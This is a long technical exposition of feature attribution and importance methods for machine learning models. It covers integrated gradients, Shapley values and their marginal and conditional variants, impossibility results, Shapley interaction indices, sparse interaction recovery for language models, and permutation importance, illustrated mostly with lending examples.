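For f = x1·x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case at (1, 1), the slope with respect to x1 is x2, which equals t along the path. That slope averages ½, so x1 gets ½, and by symmetry so does x2. If the case is at (10, 0.1), the prediction is still 1 and each input still gets ½. Kumar and colleagues found that Shapley values behave the same way when the value function averages over the data. If f is a product of d independent inputs with means of zero, each input gets f(x)/d, however large or small its own value is.

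Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For f = x1²·x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives ⅔ to x1 and ⅓ to x2, while the Shapley values are ½ each. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input along the whole path, while the Shapley values are again ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" which answer is better.

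They also argued that integrated gradients was the only path method to treat symmetric inputs equally, but others later found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) instead proved that the method is unique under four other sets of conditions. Analysts can therefore cite a uniqueness theorem for either method, and their choice depends on which axioms they prefer.

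### Marginal and conditional value functions

Age and income have no natural baseline in a lender's data, so Shapley software usually averages over the data. The marginal (also called interventional) value function fixes the known inputs and averages f over the recorded values of the others, ignoring any dependence between the known inputs and the rest. As Herbinger and colleagues point out, this is the partial dependence (PD) function. The conditional value function averages f over cases that share the known values, as an M plot does for one input.

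The table compares them for two standard normal inputs with a correlation of 0.8. Each pair gives the attributions of x1 and x2.

| Model | Case | Prediction | Average prediction | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| f = x1·x2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8, −0.6 |

In the first row, suppose x1 is income and x2 is age, so the model does not use age. Learning that the applicant's age is 1 still raises the expected income, and therefore the expected prediction, from 0 to 0.8. If income is already known, learning age adds nothing, so age's average contribution over the two orders is 0.4. The dummy axiom allows this because it applies to the value function, and age changes the conditional value function.

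In the second row, the conditional attribution of x2 is negative because x2 is 1, below its average of 1.6 among cases with x1 = 2. The average prediction for those cases is 3.2, so learning x2 after x1 lowers the expected prediction from 3.2 to 2, a change of −1.2. Learning x2 before x1 leaves the expected prediction at 0.8, a change of 0. The attribution is the average of these two changes, −0.6. Although it is negative, lowering x2 further would lower the prediction.

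Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the marginal version evaluates the model where there are no data. The marginal version is better for a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses age, provided the model's predictions for unrealistic applicants are not misleading. The conditional version can reveal that income is a proxy for age, but it is poor evidence that the model uses age directly. In the first example, the conditional version gives age 0.4 when the model ignores age, and would give it only 0.6 if the model used age alone.

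The marginal version extrapolates, as PD does. If a data set includes x1, x2 and their product as a third input, the calculation will use artificial cases in which the third input is not the product of the first two. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so that the attributions looked fair.

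Duplicated inputs cause problems for both versions. Suppose income and age are independent with means of zero, the prediction is their product, and an applicant has a value of 1 for each. Both versions give income and age ½ each. If years since leaving school is added as an exact copy of age, the conditional version gives income ⅔ and age and its copy ⅙ each, even though the predictions are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different results.

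The marginal version depends on which copy the model uses. If f uses age alone, age gets ½ and its copy gets 0, but if f uses the average of the two, each gets ¼. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be both faithful to each fitted model and stable between equally good models unless it leaves some pairs unranked. Switching to the conditional version does not help if the two inputs have equal effects.

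Readers cannot always tell from a method's name which version someone computed. The paper that introduced SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods, defined the conditional version, but Kumar and colleagues note that SHAP's general-purpose algorithm samples from the marginal distribution. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, offers two options and that recent releases default to the marginal one. The conditional version is harder to compute because analysts have to estimate a separate conditional distribution from the data for each set of known inputs.

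### Attributions as forecasts

Increasing an input that has a positive attribution can lower the prediction, although people often read the attribution as advice to increase the input. Kumar and colleagues show that this can happen even with a single input. Let f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0, so a person at x = 1, whose prediction is 2, gets an attribution of 2. But 2 is the maximum prediction, so any change in x would lower it.

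*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found a similar problem in lending data. In one model of home-equity credit applications, 41.0% of rejected applicants could have reversed the decision by changing a single input. SHAP did not give these inputs higher scores than others, and only 22.7% of its explanations included at least one of them. Restricting SHAP to changes that applicants could make raised that share to 29.7%. An applicant who tried to act on the explanation would often have worked on an input that could not reverse the decision on its own.

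Training does not reliably prevent such misreadings. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey and interviews in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They also cite an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that forecasts from attributions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

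- Complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over a baseline distribution.
- Linear: if f is a sum of functions of one input each, the attribution of each input is the one it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients. It concerns a user who sees only the attributions and must decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves when one input changes within a small interval around its current value. For example, the user might have to decide whether a higher income raises or lowers the score.

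The first assumption is that the input is continuous in this interval and that the baseline distribution includes values outside it. One training case outside the interval is enough to meet the baseline requirement. The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes models that combine either behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

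Under these assumptions, no rule for choosing between the hypotheses can satisfy

specificity + sensitivity > 1

where specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models that fit the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the lowest among those that fit the second. A coin toss achieves a total of exactly 1.

The proof works by changing the model's predictions far from the case x. If a model f uses only one input, the two properties require that input's attribution to equal f(x) minus the average prediction. Raising or lowering predictions far from x changes the average, so the attribution can be given any value while f stays the same near x. In one illustration, x is 0.1 and the baseline is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Some of the models are identical within 0.2 of x but have attributions of 0 and 1. Others have the same attribution but behave differently near x.

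This failure can occur in a model without interactions, unlike the one in the AND and OR example, where the attributions don't show how two inputs combine. It arises because the attributions depend on predictions for distant cases, which may have nothing to do with the effect of a small change to this one. Removing all interactions from a model would therefore not make its attributions reliable as local forecasts unless the curve for each input were also simple.

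Testing a rule against the worst possible model is demanding, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They considered models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the local slope in 25% to 50% of these models.

They then ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks and chose 20 test cases. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the attributions could predict which direction of change gave a higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods did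 much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

The experiments matter more than the theorem for everyday use, because people don't choose trained networks to make attributions fail. However, the experiments cover only small networks and small changes, and they don't address an analyst's questions about the difference from an average applicant. People do use attributions for the kind of question tested, though. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

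Their remedy is to call the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose slope is limited to 1, they calculate that about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect a 1% change in the output from changes of up to 5% in the inputs. The test never gives a false positive and succeeds more than 90% of the time. For a single input, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve serves the same purpose with far fewer predictions.

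### Later results

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked which functions an explanation lets someone rule out. They start with all the functions the model could be, given one of its predictions, and keep only those that would produce the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining functions are less flexible as a group, measured by how well they can fit random labels. SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but it is informative if the reader knows the tree is shallow.

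Gradients fail this test for differentiable functions in general, even though they pass Bilodeau and colleagues' test for very small changes. One can infer little about the rest of an arbitrary function from its slope at one point. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable their model is, or show that an explanation holds for a whole region around the case. They doubt that current methods would satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. A lender could follow part of their suggestion by providing ICE curves with the attributions.

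*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be nonzero for an input that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero for a relevant one. An input is relevant here if its value belongs to some minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction.

For example, suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.1 for anyone with a guarantor, 0.2 for people with only a steady job, and 0.6 for people with neither. If half the applicants have a guarantor, half have a steady job, and the two inputs are independent, the average predicted risk is 0.25. For an applicant with both, the marginal Shapley values are −0.10 for the guarantor and −0.05 for the job. The job accounts for a third of the reduction from the average, although losing it would not change this applicant's predicted risk. Its value is not zero because having a job lowers the predicted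 risk for people without a guarantor.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new value functions to correct such faults. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, instead review methods that derive scores from logical proofs about the model. Other papers give up some of the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem therefore does not apply to it, but this does not show that its scores forecast anything. The scores also have no meaningful total, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing that the method computes.

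### The case for Shapley values

Defenders can reply that a Shapley value is meant to divide up a prediction, not to forecast a change. Suppose an insurer charges a customer 200 more than average, and the customer asks how much of this is due to each item on the application. The shares have to add up to 200, but leave-one-out scores could add up to 400 or to zero. If the extra charge applies only when two conditions hold together, neither condition is more responsible than the other, so 100 each is a sensible answer. The axioms make explicit what the analyst means by a fair division, and anyone who disagrees can say which axiom to drop.

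This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but the customer may still misunderstand the bill, because removing either condition would save 200, not 100. An insurer that reports the shares should therefore also report the leave-one-out scores.

Some of the criticism also concerns a different goal, which is to learn about the outcome rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Shapley values, integrated gradients and many other methods for giving credit to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose x1 is the outcome plus some noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the model predicts x1 − x2. An auditor would want x2 to receive credit because the model uses it to remove the noise, but that credit would mislead a scientist looking for causes of the outcome.

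The strongest practical argument for Shapley values is that an analyst can compute them for many cases and plot them. A SHAP dependence plot has one point per case, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) includes one for a model of mortality over 20 years. People with the same blood pressure have different attributions for it, and colouring the points by age shows that high blood pressure raises predicted risk more for younger people.

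Such a plot can distinguish the three models of the loan applicant. The table gives the attribution of a steady job, assuming that half the applicants have a steady job, half have a guarantor, the two are independent, and the analyst uses the marginal value function.

| Model | No job, no guarantor | No job, guarantor | Job, no guarantor | Job, guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −⅛ | −⅜ | ⅛ | ⅜ |
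| OR | −⅜ | −⅛ | ⅜ | ⅛ |
| Additive | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

Among applicants with a job, those with a guarantor have a higher attribution than those without one under AND, and a lower attribution under OR. The additive model produces no scatter. The PD and accumulated local effects (ALE) curves rise by ½ in all three models, so here the plot shows an interaction that neither curve shows.

The vertical distances still do not give the effect of changing the input. Under AND, getting a job does not change the score of an applicant without a guarantor, yet the attribution rises from −⅛ to ⅛. For an applicant with a guarantor, getting a job raises the score by 1 but the attribution by only ¾. Each attribution mixes the applicant's own effect with the average effect, which makes the interaction look half as strong as it is. ICE curves would show the correct changes of 0 and 1.

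Scatter is a sign of interaction only when the attributions use the marginal value function. In the earlier example where f = x1 and the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional attribution of x1 is x1 − 0.4x2. Cases with the same x1 but different x2 therefore have different attributions for x1, although the model uses only x1 and has no interactions.

Even with the marginal version, the cause of the scatter may be unclear. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that colouring the points can suggest which input is responsible, but confirming it requires separate interaction values. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compared SHAP dependence plots with centred ICE curves on one of Friedman's test functions, in which x1 and x2 interact. Both revealed the interaction, but only the ICE curves made it immediately clear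 that each input's effect is nearly flat when x1 and x2 are both small.

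## Scoring groups of inputs

The loan applicant's steady job and guarantor each get a Shapley value of ½ whether the model requires both, accepts either or adds the two, because each value includes half of the interaction. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the interaction as a separate number. For two inputs, it is the four-corner difference, applied to the value function:

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

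The interaction term is +1 for the AND model, −1 for the OR model and 0 for the additive one. The job's leave-one-out score is this term plus v(1) − v(none), the effect of the job alone.

With three or more inputs, the difference for a pair depends on which other inputs are already known. If T is the set of those inputs, the difference becomes

Δ12(T) = v(T, 1, 2) − v(T, 1) − v(T, 2) + v(T)

and an index needs a rule for combining its values over all possible sets T.

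### Three interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined in 1999, treats the pair as one item and averages Δ12(T) over all orders of that item and the other inputs, where T is the set of inputs that come before the pair. This score equals the Shapley value of x1 when x2 is always known, minus its Shapley value when x2 is never known. The index's scores for single inputs are ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the prediction minus v(none), so adding the pair scores gives the wrong total unless they sum to zero.

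*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposed an index whose scores do add up. The analyst first chooses a maximum group size. If it is two, each input's own score is its effect when nothing else is known, v(i) − v(none). For pairs, the index orders all the inputs individually, and T is the set of inputs that come before both members of the pair. Interactions among three or more inputs go entirely into the pair scores.

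*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the scores by weighted least squares. For every set of known inputs, the scores of the inputs and pairs inside it should add up to as close as possible to v. The fit must be exact when nothing is known and when everything is known, so these scores also add up to the prediction minus v(none). With a maximum group size of one, the method returns the ordinary Shapley values.

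Suppose a lender's score is x1·x2·x3, so an applicant needs a steady job, a guarantor and a clean payment record. For an applicant with all three and a baseline of none, Δ12 is 1 if x3 is already known and 0 otherwise. In the Shapley interaction index, x3 comes before the combined pair in half of the orders, so the pair scores ½. In the Shapley–Taylor index, x3 has to come before both x1 and x2, which happens in a third of the orders, so the pair scores ⅓. The last two columns of the table show the sum of the scores when only some of the inputs are known.

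| Method | Each input | Each pair | Sum of all scores | One input known (true score 0) | Two inputs known (true score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values only | ⅓ | none | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ | ⅓ | 1⅙ |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 0 | ⅓ |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 | −⅙ | ⅙ |

Faith-Shap's total squared error here is half that of Shapley–Taylor and a tenth that of Shapley values alone. But it gives each input a negative score, −⅙, although none of them ever lowers the applicant's result. These scores would mislead someone who read them without the pair scores.

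Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley–Taylor's scores for single inputs ignore everything that happens once other inputs are known. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the actual effects of 1 and −0.1. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which wrongly suggests that working together helps. If each pair instead subtracts 0.2, the payoff for all 11 people is zero, and so is every Shapley–Taylor score.

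Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example of a majority vote, which with three inputs scores 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which they find unreasonable for a function that depends entirely on combinations. Faith-Shap's formula does too. The table compares this model with two others, again for an applicant who meets all three conditions.

| Model | Score with one condition | Score with two | Shapley–Taylor: input, pair | Faith-Shap: input, pair |
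|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three required | 0 | 0 | 0, ⅓ | −⅙, ½ |
| Any two of three | 0 | 1 | 0, ⅓ | ⅓, 0 |
| Additive, ⅓ each | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓, 0 | ⅓, 0 |

Shapley–Taylor can't distinguish a lender that requires all three conditions from one that requires any two, although an applicant who meets all three and then loses one would be rejected by the first lender and still accepted by the second. Faith-Shap separates those two but can't distinguish "any two" from the additive model. Pair scores, like Shapley values, can therefore be identical for different models. Only a score for the group of three would distinguish all three models, since it is 1 for "all three", −2 for "any two" and 0 for the additive model.

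### The decomposition behind the scores

All three indices are different ways of dividing up the same pieces. Any value function can be written as a sum

v(S) = Σ a(R), over all groups R contained in S

where a(none) = v(none), a(1) = v(1) − v(none), a(1, 2) is the four-corner difference, and larger groups follow the same pattern. Each piece is what remains of a group's effect after subtracting the pieces of all the smaller groups inside it. In x1·x2·x3, only the piece for the group of three is nonzero. Shapley values split it equally among the three inputs, and Shapley–Taylor splits it equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap gives ½ to each pair and takes ⅙ back from each input.

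*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) arranges explanations of this kind in a sequence that starts with Shapley values, adds pairs, then groups of three, and ends with groups of all d inputs. At that last step, the scores are the pieces themselves, so nothing remains to divide.

If the analyst computes the pieces for every case, they form a functional decomposition of the model, like those of functional ANOVA and second-order accumulated local effects (ALE). The value function determines which decomposition they form. The marginal version builds the pieces from partial dependence (PD) functions, so an input that the model ignores gets a score of zero, as does every group that contains it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley–Taylor index loses this property with the conditional version. For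 example, the model f = x1 does not use x2 and has no interaction. If both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional version still gives x1 a score of 1, x2 a score of 0.8 and the pair a score of −0.8 for a case at (1, 1).

In the marginal version, the sign of a pair's score can change from case to case. Suppose that in the AND model, half the applicants have a steady job and, independently, half have a guarantor. The pair scores +¼ for applicants who have both or neither, and −¼ for those who have exactly one. The baseline must therefore be fixed, as in the comparison of AND with OR, for a negative score to show that two inputs duplicate each other in the model.

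### Estimating the scores by sampling

Calculating the scores exactly requires v for all 2^d sets of inputs, as it does for Shapley values. The number of scores also grows with the number of inputs. There are 161,700 groups of three among 100 inputs, and a 512-word film review has 130,816 pairs of words.

SHAP-IQ, a sampling method from 2023, evaluates the model on random sets of inputs. For each group, it multiplies every output by a positive or negative weight and averages the results, so one model call contributes to all the scores. The estimates are noisy. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that with m samples and n inputs, the bound on the variance grows in proportion to n/m for pairs and n²/m for groups of three. A later method, KernelSHAP-IQ, fits all the scores by regression. It is more accurate but needs enough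 samples to estimate every coefficient.

The Python library shapiq implements these methods and lets the analyst set the maximum group size. Its *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?* gives the example of house prices, where longitude and latitude matter together because it takes both to locate an expensive area such as San Francisco.

Thies and colleagues estimate the scores less directly, with a method they call ProxySHAP. They fit boosted trees to the sampled outputs and calculate the trees' interaction scores exactly, in one pass over the leaves for each group. Because the trees only approximate the model, a second step samples the difference between the two and corrects the scores. This correction helps with fewer than about 30 inputs, or when the number of samples is far larger than n for pairs or n² for groups of three. Otherwise it can add more noise than it removes.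 In a test with 60 to 72 inputs on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

Across 54 data sets of tables, text, images and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods with both small and large numbers of samples. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which favours a method built on trees, but the advantage remained for neural networks. The main comparison measures how accurately each method estimates a chosen index, not whether that index is a good explanation.

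### Sparse recovery for language models

Single-word attributions for the review "Her acting never fails to impress" count "never" and "fails" as making it positive, although each word is negative on its own. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this sentence in *SPEX* to show why explanations of language models need interactions. Their method, also called SPEX, masks some of the words and records how the model's output changes. It relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the 2^n possible groups in an input of n words matter much.

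SPEX represents the output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one per group. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the average of Δ12(T) over all sets T. Once the large coefficients are known, simple formulas convert them into Shapley values or any of the interaction indices. SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps.

1. Choose the masks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred buckets, and each bucket reveals only their sum. Because few coefficients are large, many buckets contain just one.
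2. Repeat the measurements with certain inputs switched from masked to visible or the reverse. This flips the sign of a coefficient according to which inputs its group contains. The pattern of signs spells out the group, in an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels.
3. Use the groups already found to separate the remaining mixtures, and continue until no more can be decoded.

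SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs because it never lists the possible groups, but it still needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using a second regularity. When a group has a large coefficient, the groups formed by leaving out one of its members usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups did. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits them to the masked outputs and extracts the largest coefficients from the fitted trees.

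Butler and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. The number of calls was α·n·log2(n), with α between 2 and 8. The table gives the number of calls needed to explain one input at α = 8.

| Task | Inputs | Number of inputs | Model | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 | DistilBERT | 16,400–36,900 |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | Words | 256–512 | Llama-3-8B | 16,400–36,900 |
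| Questions about several articles (HotpotQA) | Sentences | 64–128 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3,100–7,200 |
| Image captions (MS-COCO) | Image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP | 2,800–4,400 |

Faithfulness here is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation reproduces on new random masks. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher on average than the LASSO, a regression that gives each input a single coefficient. Both methods used the same masks, so the interaction terms required no extra model calls. ProxySPEX kept improving with more masks after the LASSO had stopped.

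Kang and colleagues had reported gains of up to 20% for SPEX over single-input methods, but in the later tests SPEX was competitive with the LASSO, a strong baseline, only when there were many masks. SHAP does much worse than either on this measure. Its R² is below zero, so always predicting the average output would be more accurate. This is partly because Shapley values give extra weight to very small and very large sets of inputs, whereas this test weights all sets equally.

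Equal weighting also makes the test somewhat artificial. For a review of 400 words, nearly every random mask hides between 170 and 230 of them. A high R² therefore shows that the explanation predicts the model's response to text with about half its words hidden, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond if the reviewer changed one word. The test also raises the same worry about unrealistic inputs as PD.

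Sparsity appears to be common in language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found it in a dozen combinations of model and data set, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. According to the same paper, theory predicts sparsity when very large groups have no effect of their own and the output doesn't collapse too quickly as inputs are hidden. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the output for all masked versions of a prompt with little error. But ten inputs form 1,024 possible groups, so 5% is still 51 interactions.

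These methods fail if the structure they assume is missing. SPEX can miss interactions that are not sparse, and Butler and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees do poorly when a large group matters but its smaller subgroups do not. An analyst can detect these failures by checking R² on masks the method has not used.

### When the extra scores are worth having

The same check shows whether an analyst needs interactions. If single-input scores reproduce nearly all the variation on new masks, adding pair scores will lengthen the explanation without improving it much. Otherwise, larger groups could explain at most the remaining variation.

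The strongest evidence for interaction scores comes from tasks where a program acts on them. Butler and colleagues switched off some attention heads (internal components that combine information from different words) in three sets of layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The reduced model answered history questions more accurately when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep than when they used the LASSO. Scores for single heads are unreliable when several are switched off at once, because two heads may be able to replace each other.

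Interaction scores can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is one example, and confirming the explanation would require testing the model on a reworded puzzle. In another case, with 128 sentences, the group of three with the strongest interaction was the one that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer the question.

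For the rejected loan applicant, a few pair scores with a fixed baseline are worth reporting because they show whether losing the guarantor would matter. They do not make attributions reliable for predicting the effects of small changes, because the failure that Bilodeau and colleagues identified can occur in a model without interactions.

People may struggle to read the longer list. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to preserve its faithfulness on film reviews and image captions, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores. Common displays show only the strongest interactions. *HyperSHAP* (2025) describes the UpSet plot, which has a bar for each group, in order of size, with connected dots below it marking the group's members. If a plot shows ten groups, the analyst should report the R² of those ten, because the R² of all 200 includes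 groups that the reader never sees.

Little evidence shows that interaction scores help people understand models better. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting inputs. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* rated attributions easier to understand than rules or counterfactual examples, but such ratings do not show that the clinicians understood the attributions correctly.

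*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured how explanations affected people's decisions in 3,735 case reviews. The 37 reviewers, who included professional fraud analysts, saw either one of eight versions of single-input Shapley values or no explanation. The explanations made reviewers more confident, but no version made them more accurate. A trial that asked reviewers only how confident they felt could therefore make a useless explanation look successful. Measures such as faithfulness and sparsity did not predict which explanations people would find clear or useful. The study did not include interaction scores, which might do better, but a higher R² is not evidence that they would.

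## Ranking inputs across a data set

An importance score is a single number that measures how much an input matters to a model across a data set. A regulator reviewing a lender's model with 100 inputs can't study the curve for every input, let alone the surface for every pair, and will usually start with the inputs that score highest. If age has a misleadingly low score, the regulator may never draw its curve.

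### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's average error when analysts shuffle one input's values among the cases. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. Shuffling keeps the input's values but breaks their link to the outcome and to the other inputs, so the error rises if the model relied on that input to predict well. Each shuffle gives a slightly different result, so analysts average over several.

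The score measures how much an input helps accuracy, which can differ from how much the model uses it. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.05 to the predicted risk of everyone born on an odd date, although the date has nothing to do with default. On new applicants, shuffling the odd and even dates leaves the average squared error unchanged, so the score is about zero even though the model treats the two groups differently.

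Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases, such as 20-year-olds with 40 years of employment. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to Boston house prices, and it explained 92% of the variation in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the regression's squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they shuffled only the part of that input that the other inputs do not predict, the error rose by 0.72. A random forest fitted to the same data showed much less of this inflation.

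### Conditional permutation importance

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposes a conditional version that shuffles an input only within groups of cases that have similar values of correlated inputs. A 20-year-old then swaps years of employment only with other young people. This avoids most extrapolation if the groups are narrow. With many correlated inputs, however, the groups have to be wide to contain enough cases, and some extrapolation returns.

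Another approach is to remove the input, refit the model and record how much accuracy falls. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* shows that for a linear regression, conditional shuffling gives an input about twice the score that removing it and refitting does, so the two methods rank inputs in the same order. Both measure what an input adds to the information in all the others. An analyst can also condition on only some of the other inputs. *xplainfi* (2026) describes this option for software in R.

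### Global Shapley scores

Shapley values divide up one prediction, so a global score has to combine the values from many cases. Averaging them directly gives every input zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Analysts therefore average the absolute values or the squares. They still have to choose between marginal and conditional value functions. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found that one input had a marginal Shapley value of 448 for a house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0. The value was this large because the calculation included predictions as low as −1,000.

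### What correlation does in a linear model

Zhu and Apley worked out these scores for linear models with standard normal inputs. They assumed f is known exactly, so extrapolation causes no errors. The table uses a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, while x3 is independent of both. The Shapley scores are averages of squares.

| Score | f = x1: score of x1 | f = x1: score of x2 | f = x1 + x2 + ½x3: score of x1 | f = x1 + x2 + ½x3: score of x3 |
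|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Marginal Shapley | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Conditional Shapley | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.25 |

Permutation scores are twice the marginal Shapley scores here, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Among cases with the same x2, the variance of x1 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Conditional shuffling therefore replaces each x1 with a similar value, and the score falls from 2 to 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. In the larger model, x3 then ranks above x1, although the coefficient of x1 is twice as large. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional permutation scores of x1 and x2 approach zero.

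Conditional Shapley scores have a different fault, which is that they can give credit to an input the model ignores. When f = x1, the attributions are x1 − 0.45x2 for the first input and 0.45x2 for the second. Averaging their squares gives 0.39 and 0.20, so x2 gets about half the score of x1 even though the model doesn't use it. Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the predictions among the inputs, share this fault. For the same model, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) gives formulas that assign about 0.6 to x1 and 0.4 to x2.

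Some authors use "marginal" for another kind of score. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines marginal importance as the accuracy gained by predicting from one input alone instead of predicting a constant. An input can score high merely because it is correlated with a useful one.

### The case for conditional scores

In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend conditional or refitting methods because ordinary permutation depends on predictions where there are no data. Their main test used ten inputs, five of which had the same coefficient. When two of those five were correlated at 0.9, ordinary permutation scores tended to rank them too high. The conditional and refitting scores produced the same order of importance for random forests, neural networks and linear models.

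Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that these methods lower the scores of correlated inputs, and they call this the "compensation effect". For linear models, an analyst can correct an input's score by dividing it by the share of that input's variance that the other inputs do not explain. For other models, they suggest removing or shuffling two correlated inputs together and refitting. In f = x1 + x2, this would reveal a large joint effect that neither conditional score shows.

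They also ranked inputs for a random forest fitted to the bicycle data. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they refitted the forest after shuffling, probably because other inputs, such as feeling temperature, carry much of the same information. Someone choosing which measurements to keep would want the ranking from the refitted forest.

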